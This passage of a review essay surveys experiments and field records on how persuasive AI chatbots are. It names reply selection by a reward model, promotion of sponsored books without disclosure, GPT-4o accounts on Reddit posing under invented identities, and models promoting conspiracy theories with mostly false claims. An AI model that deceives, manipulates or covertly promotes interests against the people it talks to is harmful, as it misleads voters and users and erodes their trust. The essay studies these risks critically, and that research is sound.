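Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by about twice that. The March 2025 version moved opinion by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62, presumably because OpenAI had changed the post-training. By the fitted line, it would take roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power to add as much.

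The researchers then tried two kinds of post-training aimed specifically at persuasion. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no clear difference. In the second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

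Selection added 2.32 points to the open models' average of 7.3. It raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on an average of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

The researchers also gave the models one of eight prompts, and the choice of prompt made a difference. The plainest, "Be as persuasive as you can", produced a shift of 8.34 points. A prompt to supply facts and evidence produced 10.60, or 27% more. Two techniques with a good reputation in political psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain prompt. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing draws out people's own experiences.

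### Persuasion and accuracy

The factual claims were often wrong. Using a model with web search, which they validated against professional fact-checkers, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 466,769 claims and found 81% of them more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
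|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, could be chance | +4.9 |

The prompt to supply facts also reduced accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options they had tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

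The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. In one test, when the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, the share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but persuasion did not increase. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to produce one fact after another runs out of true ones that support its case.

### Voters in three countries

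Opinions about presidential candidates should be harder to change than opinions about single policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trial, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to PsyPost, about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, and chatbots could also persuade voters in the Canadian and Polish trials.

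A shift of 3.9 points is less than half of what the British trials typically found for policies, which fits the finding that written messages also have less effect on familiar subjects. It is still surprisingly large for a six-minute conversation late in a campaign, when nearly everyone has taken a side.

Argyle (2025) notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the chatbots persuaded much less when the researchers barred them from making factual claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions.

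Nature Asia (2025) stresses that participants in the trial knew the AI would try to persuade them, and AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) adds that the researchers randomised the direction of persuasion to avoid favouring one side. A covert campaign would neither disclose its aim nor randomise its direction. Its targets might be less guarded, but they would also be free to leave the conversation, whereas the trial's participants had volunteered, as Science Media Centre Spain notes.

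### Models against expert persuaders

Earlier comparisons had mostly set models against ordinary people recruited online, and on average found little difference in persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set models against the best human persuaders they could find. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people talked by text with either a person or a model, without being told which. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

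The human persuaders came from four groups:

- The 132 laypeople were a representative sample of workers from an online recruitment site.
- The 87 tournament winners were the best of 1,154 such workers, who had competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations.
- The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research.
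- The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour.

The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still did better than every group:

| Persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
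| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and no estimate was above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

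In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which could have been chance. Measured against the AI within each experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The debaters' deficit in the table is smaller because it compares them with the AI's average over three experiments.)

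These results overturn McKenna's estimate that AI persuades about as well as people do, at least for conversations in text. They don't show what would happen face to face, where a canvasser can use voice, expression and a friendly manner. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, so a model that persuaded better than they did may still be less persuasive than a listener's sister or doctor.

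The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, and 2,782 people answered. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The models' remaining effect is evidence that participants had not just been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

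### The quantity of information

The debaters took around 95 seconds to write each reply of about 54 words, while the models answered in less than a second with 294 words. Over six or seven exchanges, a model wrote about 1,900 words.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore slowed some of the models down. They made these models wait about 92 seconds before each reply, and aimed for an average length of 51 words. A model does not keep exactly to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the instruction daily with this formula:

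next target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of conversations completed, and *M* is the model's average length so far. If *E* is 51 and a model has averaged 61 words over the first half of the conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words.

When the models were limited to human length and speed, their 4-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The limits did not change the models' general knowledge or their skill at choosing arguments, so these alone cannot explain the original lead.

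The number of checkable claims probably explains much of the difference. Models made about 37 per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. With the limits, participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how much they had enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with models, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion.

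In a logarithmic relationship, each new claim adds less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. The estimate from the earlier British trials was 0.30 points per additional claim. At that constant rate, 25 more claims would have added 7.5 points, well above the measured gain.

However, the limits that the researchers randomly assigned changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so we can't tell how much the number of claims mattered on its own. Perhaps each claim persuades people a little, or perhaps a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items, or a fast, dense reply may leave them less time to think of objections. Which explanation is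 right affects whether such persuasion is honest, because length alone doesn't give people a reason to change their minds, as a good argument does.

The volume of text now looks more important than its style, which Floridi and Chiriatti had suggested would make machine-written lies credible. They also predicted that cheap text would flood the public, and something similar happened within single conversations in these experiments. A model can supply dozens of relevant claims in a quarter of an hour because writing them takes almost no time.

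### Differences between models

One large study doesn't fit this explanation well. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. They used two American issues, a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They reused the prompt that had worked best in the British trials, which told models to supply facts, but it gave no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade.

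In the second experiment, the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive, raising its effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but made GPT-5 less persuasive, cutting its effect from 20.4 to 11.0. These figures count people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 0–100 scale. When the researchers had another model rate the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers had no clear link with persuasion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was most strongly linked to persuasion.

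The causation in that last result may run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already starting to agree, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also rated the prominence of sources and numbers on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than counting claims. So the study does not refute the idea that making more claims is more persuasive, but it shows that telling a model to use more facts can make it less persuasive. GPT-5 seems to have used a more effective approach without that instruction.

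The ranking of companies was fairly stable. In the second experiment, from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 11.8. The estimates are rough, and the companies have since replaced these models. Two issues are too few to show that one company's models persuade better in general.

The first experiment compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On tuition fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and the video by an estimated 5.9, a figure the researchers took from an earlier study and adjusted for differences between the samples. The chatbots ought to do better, since they get several minutes of someone's attention and the video gets a minute at most. A campaign would also want to know what each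 minute costs and how many voters would agree to the conversation.

### Petitions, donations and purchases

The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action that takes slightly more effort than changing a rating on a screen. Models tried to persuade people in the UK to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

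Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing was only 0.05. With so few conditions, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5, so this result alone is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. The second experiment, which compared eight strategies, adds to that evidence. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for getting signatures increased signing by 23.7 points. It combined all the others, which included getting people to plan when and how they would act and asking for a small commitment before a larger one.

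Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already supported it. Supporters who haven't signed don't need more facts about nuclear weapons. The quantity of information may therefore explain why people change their minds but not what gets them to act.

The effect on donations was also real but small. In the last experiment of the contest with experts, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues correctly describe the model as more than three times as effective, but the difference is less than 15 pence.

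The sums were tiny, and people had only just received the money, so giving it away may have felt easier than paying from their own pocket. The result does not show that a model could get someone to sign up for monthly payments, which require more trust. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

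Shopping may be a more immediate use for this technology, since a company can profit from persuasion even if it lasts only until the customer pays. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose a book from a large catalogue. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine put these books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot displayed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did.

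Only 22.3% of those who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias. A chatbot instructed to hide its intentions was less effective, at 40.7%, but only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias. An explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of open promotion.

The participants were choosing an unread book from an unfamiliar catalogue, so they had little reason to resist a recommendation. Most of those who had preferred their book to a dollar in cash still did after learning which books were sponsored, which suggests that they had not chosen books they disliked. But the participants had asked for help finding a book, and the chatbot promoted sponsored books without disclosing the sponsorship. Under the distinction between persuasion and manipulation set out earlier, this was manipulation even if every book description was true.

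### Tailoring and polarisation

Floridi and Chiriatti expected software to tailor texts to each reader, and so to increase polarisation. The best-known evidence for tailoring is a debate experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. 900 people debated an issue online with either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal details about them, such as their age, education and politics. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when they faced GPT-4 with these details than when they faced a person without them. Without the details, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person.

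An 81% increase in odds raises a probability from 50% to 64% if the odds start out even. The margin of error was wide, from an increase of 26% to one of 161%, which would put that probability between 56% and 72%. More importantly, the figure compares GPT-4 when it had personal details with people who did not have them. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the details, and 900 people split between four kinds of debate are too few to measure that difference well.

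The larger British trials directly compared tailored and untailored conversations, using three methods of tailoring. The researchers put a participant's own explanation of their views into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal data, or used such data to select replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to a shift of 8.5 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point.

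Trials of written messages have had mixed results. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements matched to readers' personalities worked better than unmatched ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts, and later Argyle and colleagues, found no clear benefit from customised messages. The evidence suggests that tailoring helps, but its effect is only about a twentieth of that of an untailored conversation. The largest trial should be given the most weight because it measured this effect most precisely.

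These experiments measure the value of knowing about a person in advance, but a conversation also adapts to whatever the person says in it. If someone objects to a road charge because they drive a van for a living, the chatbot can respond to that objection without any earlier data about them. Some of conversation's advantage over fixed messages may therefore come from this simple kind of tailoring, which needs no surveillance and which privacy rules would not prevent.

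None of this evidence supports the claim that tailoring leads to polarisation. Opinions polarise when people on opposite sides move further apart, but the chatbots in these trials often moved people towards the other side. They softened Trump voters' views of Harris, and in the contest with experts they won over nearly half of the people who had opposed the position.

However, the researchers decided which side the chatbot would argue for. Outside an experiment, people can choose a chatbot that agrees with them, and a campaign can choose whom to contact. The petition study suggests that if chatbots are especially good at getting existing supporters to act, a campaign may find it more useful to use them on its own supporters than to try to convert the other side. Public life could then become more heated even if nobody's opinions changed. Floridi and Chiriatti may still turn out to be right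 about polarisation, but for a different reason from the one they gave.

### Whether truth has an advantage

If people respond to facts, true conclusions should be easier to argue for because more facts support them. In an encouraging early result, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues studied theories about events that were still developing. AIhub describes a related study in which the arguments also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so people were not simply deferring to a machine.

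But those models had been arguing for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Participants then talked with a model that argued either for or against the theory. The models were allowed to lie except where noted in the table.

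| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
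| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage when the models could lie. The standard version of GPT-4o, which has OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, promoted conspiracy theories almost as readily as the version without those safeguards.

The contest between experts and models suggests why. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Someone reading several claims a minute cannot look them up, so claims that seem factual persuade about as well as facts.

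When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as good at debunking them. In 15% of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, it did not really argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it after it started listing facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before. Yet it made about the same number of relevant claims, averaged across promoting and debunking. The number of claims therefore cannot fully explain its persuasiveness, and how well the available claims support the conclusion must also matter.

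Accuracy did not remove the effect entirely, as the standard model still raised belief by about 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A fact-checker who examined one of these conversations claim by claim would find little to object to, but a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is known as paltering.

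GPT-5.2, a newer model, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only about a fifth of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three companies' models did not behave this way, so this was a design choice and not an automatic result of greater ability. Anyone who wants to use a model to persuade people dishonestly can choose a more compliant one, or one with its safeguards removed.

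Debunking had a clearer advantage on two measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after the model promoted the theory. In the last experiment, participants drafted a social media post before and after the conversation, and debunking had a much stronger effect than promotion, perhaps because people are more careful with their reputation than with their private beliefs. The share who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking but rose by only about 9 after promotion by Claude or Grok, and that increase could have been due to chance.

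For ethical reasons, nobody published these posts, and the researchers corrected the false claims straight after each conversation. In the first experiment, the correction brought belief down to 5.8 points below where it had started. This suggests that corrections can work, at least when they are immediate and come from the same source. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get no such correction, and the researchers could not ethically test how long an uncorrected belief would last.

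## Field experiments and records of real campaigns

A field experiment from November 2026 tested whether a chatbot could change people's political opinions during everyday use, when politics came up among requests for things like recipes and work emails. The trial ran for eight weeks with 3,160 people. Whenever a participant discussed a certain policy, the chatbot quietly argued against their view, which moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much.

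If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 0–100 scale, those shifts are a little under 1 point and 9 points. Nine points is close to what the British survey trials found, so these participants were probably not unusually stubborn, even though the quiet approach had very little effect on them.

The trial covered one policy, and people may hold firmer views on that policy than on others. The subject also came up only a few times per person, whereas an open conversation stays on it for several minutes. The effect may therefore be small because the chatbot argued so little, and someone who asks about the same policy every day might change their view more. The researchers had no control over what else people read during the eight weeks. Random assignment stops this other reading from favouring either group, but the reading still makes a small effect harder to measure. It also makes the trial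 more realistic, because a real attempt at influence would face the same competition.

The sample is small for measuring such a slight shift. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, with a correlation of 0.8 between people's first and last answers, 3,160 participants would give a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations. The true effect could then be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate. Even twice the estimate would be about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

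### A covert test on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". In a test that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers had GPT-4o argue there from anonymous accounts without telling the other users. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) puts these accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds.

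OpenAI had run a similar test without deceiving anyone. GPT-4o wrote arguments like those on the forum, and contractors rated them against human ones, placing the model at about the 78th percentile. The live accounts did better by more than a standard deviation, and Linch takes this as a sign that controlled tests may understate what a model can do.

The accounts also had the advantage of false identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. This was manipulation, because readers could not examine such claims as they could an argument about policy. The false identities also make the result hard to interpret, since nobody can tell how much of the success came from them and how much from GPT-4o's arguments.

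Critics condemned the test mainly because the forum's users had not agreed to be in an experiment. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments. People who had come for a sincere argument, sometimes about painful subjects, had been talking to a machine with a made-up past. The researchers dropped their plan to publish. Linch agrees that the test was unethical but thinks the lack of consent made it more realistic, because anyone using AI to deceive the public will not ask for consent either.

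The 98th percentile is a rank among people who post replies, and it doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. Posters lose nothing by awarding a delta, and no one checked whether they still held their new view a month later. The forum is also an unusually good place to persuade people, because posters there, unlike most voters, have asked for counterarguments and will read them.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

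Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, tracked political advertisements that campaigns had made or altered with AI. By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In May it had found 33, with about $20 million spent. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that a later release put the spending at $187 million or more.

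Pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 80% of the advertisements on the September list and 83% of the spending, and pro-Democratic sponsors for 11% and 14%. Most of the advertisements, 69%, carried no notice that AI had been used. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found some advertisements by searching for such notices. They found others through news reports and by looking for AI visuals and deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did. All these methods could easily miss an advertisement with ordinary footage and a script written by a language model, so the Wesleyan Media Project describes its figures as an undercount.

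This spending is poor evidence about fluent text. Much of it paid for television and online video with AI-generated images, and nearly all the money in such a campaign goes on airtime. Tadepalli reports that campaigns admitted the advertisements had not worked very well. That may be a fair judgement of synthetic video, but it is little evidence of whether a language model can argue persuasively.

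### Chatbots that text voters

Text messages come closer to what the survey experiments tested. US campaigns send billions of them each election cycle, and some now let a chatbot answer replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local support, but he used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel that someone was listening.

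A person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter answers. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* gives figures from Vector Political, a firm that sells the service. About 5–10% of people reply, and 10–20% of those send ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million messages that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred messages. That is lower than the reply rate, perhaps because many people got several messages or because the firm did not count replies such as "stop" as conversations.

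A campaign quoted by CBS News did worse. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered the chatbot, and that 10–20% of those who answered stayed engaged for an hour or more. They may not have been paying attention for the whole hour, since texting can involve long pauses. But a few people do seem to enjoy it, and NPR quotes a partner at Vector Political who says that some voters talk to the firm's chatbot for hours.

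Phone calls had the same problem two years earlier. Before the March 2024 primaries, the congressional candidate Matt Diemer used an AI voice that called voters and introduced itself as "Ashley, an artificial intelligence volunteer". Most people who answered hung up within seconds, according to The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024). The company behind the calls said that fewer than one in ten people answer automated calls, whether the voice is AI or a recording of a person.

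None of these figures measures persuasion. To measure it, a campaign would have to leave out some voters at random and compare the two groups' opinions or votes afterwards. The firms' clients are reluctant even to say they use chatbots, partly to protect what Vector Political's partner calls their "secret sauce" and partly because they don't know how the public would react.

### What such a campaign could gain

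A rough calculation can show what to expect from these reply rates. Suppose that:

- a campaign texts 100,000 people;
- 1.7% of them reply, which is 1,700 people;
- a fifth of those stay for a real conversation, which is 340 people;
- support for the candidate rises by 10 percentage points among the 340 and does not change among anyone else.

The campaign gains 34 supporters. Across all 100,000 people, support rises by about a thirtieth of a percentage point:

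average shift = share who reply × share of those who stay × shift among those who stay

The 10-point shift is generous, because it comes from survey trials about policies. Opinions of presidential candidates moved much less. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | People who stay | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 34 |
| The chatbot is twice as persuasive | 340 | 68 |
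| 10% of people reply | 2,000 | 200 |
| Only a seventh of the shift lasts until the vote | 340 | 5 |

The last row uses roughly the fraction of the persuasive effect that remained when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their contest between models and expert persuaders. A campaign that texts people in the final week would lose less of the effect.

An American congressional district has about 760,000 residents. If the campaign texted all of them, including children, it would gain about 260 supporters under the original assumptions, enough to decide only a very close race. This estimate doesn't count the people the messages annoy. One voter in Cleveland told NPR that she got up to five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed". If one in every 3,000 people who didn't stay to talk turned against the candidate out of irritation, the campaign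 would have no net gain.

The reply rate has far more room to grow than the chatbot's persuasiveness. The most persuasive chatbot the British researchers thought they could build would move opinion by about 16 points, 1.6 times the shift assumed here. Raising the reply rate from 1.7% to 10%, the top of Vector Political's range, would multiply the gain by nearly six. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. A propagandist would therefore usually gain more by reaching more people than by making the message more persuasive.

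### The cost of persuading one voter

Floridi and Chiriatti based much of their forecast on price. The price of writing has fallen almost to nothing, but the price of persuading someone has fallen much less. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. With a language model, a campaign would pay between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods, a saving of between a quarter and about a half.

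The reason is that the cost has two parts:

cost per persuaded voter = (cost of getting one person to listen + cost of the conversation) / share of listeners persuaded

A language model makes the conversation nearly free and can persuade a larger share of listeners, but it doesn't make strangers more likely to answer the phone. In the texting example, if each message cost 3 cents (an assumed price), the campaign would pay $3,000 for 34 supporters, or about $88 each, even if the chatbot cost nothing to run. If only five of them still supported the candidate on election day, each would have cost $600.

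The estimate by Chen's team may be out of date because it rests on Claude 3.5, which was about as persuasive as human-made material. When Chen and colleagues tested newer models in August 2025, the effect on opinions about tuition fees was about one and a half times that of the campaign video. If persuasion improved by that much and reaching people cost the same, the estimate would fall to between about $32 and $50. But the participants were paid, and the share of people persuaded could be much lower among voters who simply answered a text message.

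### Influence operations

Unlike campaigns, covert operations can lie freely and don't have to worry about a candidate's reputation, but they have to build an audience without revealing who they are.

Investigators often describe their reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI as an investigator, proposed in 2020. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation's material has spread |
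|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or another concrete action, or calls for violence |

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used its models in countries such as Russia, China and Iran. The first report, written when models were weaker, covered five operations, and none scored above 2. Tadepalli calls them "*hilariously* ineffective", and notes that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. In a report from February 2025, OpenAI described an operation, probably Chinese, that used its models to write Spanish articles critical of the United States. Mainstream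 news outlets in Latin America published them, some apparently as paid content. That operation got further by using an old technique, placing its articles with outlets that already had readers.

The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it, so a category 1 operation could convince everyone in a small extremist forum, and a category 4 operation could reach millions of readers without persuading them. OpenAI also has some interest in showing that criminals and governments achieve little with its products, although it would gain nothing from hiding a failure to spread, because outsiders can see it.

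In a 2025 article in PNAS Nexus, Wack and colleagues studied one case in more depth, a propaganda website with ties to Russia, before and after it began to use GPT-3. Afterwards the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This is the best evidence from a real operation for Floridi and Chiriatti's prediction about disinformation, and it fits the experiment in which GPT-3's propaganda nearly matched the human originals. The site produced more articles without a loss of quality. But the comparison covers two periods at one website, so something else, such as a bigger budget, could have contributed to the growth. The researchers surveyed readers they had recruited, so the results could not show how many people found the site on their own or what those people thought of it.

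Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found arguing against American controls on the export of AI chips. He doubts that a slogan from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind. He is probably right about a single post, but the purpose of such an operation can be to make an opinion look common, so its success may not depend on the quality of its arguments. Testing that would require showing people one feed with many such accounts and another without them. Neither the Breakout Scale nor anyone's impression of social media can replace such a test.

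### Why voters are harder to persuade than participants

In surveys, chatbots now persuade people better than champion debaters do, but the records of real campaigns contain no clear case of a chatbot swaying an electorate. Several differences between surveys and campaigns help explain this.

First, a campaign can't count on people's attention, whereas participants in the British trials had signed up for a survey and set the time aside. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and contrasts it with canvassing, where the canvasser has to get a foot in the door before it closes. He also suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a settled view is harder still.

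Campaigns may also lose the main advantage of chatbots by having them send short texts. In the survey by Chen and colleagues in November 2025, the typical participant typed 68 words over seven turns and the chatbot typed 757. Hardly anyone would read that much in a text message from a campaign. Convos, which supplies chatbots to campaigns, has them say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their models to short, slow replies, the models did no better than well-coached debaters. A chatbot that texts like a person would therefore probably be about as persuasive as a good human volunteer. Unlike a volunteer, it can still talk to thousands of people at once and answer within 30 seconds in any language.

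The people who reply to a candidate's chatbot may also be mostly well-informed supporters, among whom chatbots may have less of an advantage over human persuaders. In the same contest, the models' lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. It was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, though this last group had less room to become more favourable. A smaller advantage in persuasion would matter less if the campaign wanted to get supporters to vote or donate. One organiser who advises Democrats told NPR that texting can still help with turnout.

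Competing messages are another obstacle. In a typical survey experiment, one chatbot argues unopposed before researchers measure opinion. In an election, the other side replies, the news changes and friends offer their own views. If both parties used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out, although neither party could safely stop using them. The eight-week trial left these influences in place and found a tiny effect, but its chatbot also did little arguing, so the trial can't show how much competition weakens an argument.

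Trust also differs between survey experiments and real campaigns. Participants in a university survey have good reason to think that the people running it are who they say they are. Recipients of a political text have much less reason to, and the voter in Cleveland said she would have no idea who was on the other side even if the AI claimed to give her good information. Josh Justice, who runs a political texting company, told NPR that campaigns should immediately reveal that a persuasive chatbot is writing. Nathan Rifkin, whose firm works for progressive groups, fears that a voter could lead a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Researchers running a survey experiment have no candidate to embarrass, so they can use the most forceful approach, while a cautious campaign may give its chatbot a much blander script.

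Linch places current AI somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion, which he defines to include changing opinions in conversation, holding people's attention, building relationships and shaping what a whole public takes for granted. A low rating is compatible with the debaters' defeat because arguing well is only one part of persuasion in this broad sense. Linch trusts the apparent lack of real-world effects more than the experiments, but admits that it is surprisingly hard to know.

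### What the missing evidence can show

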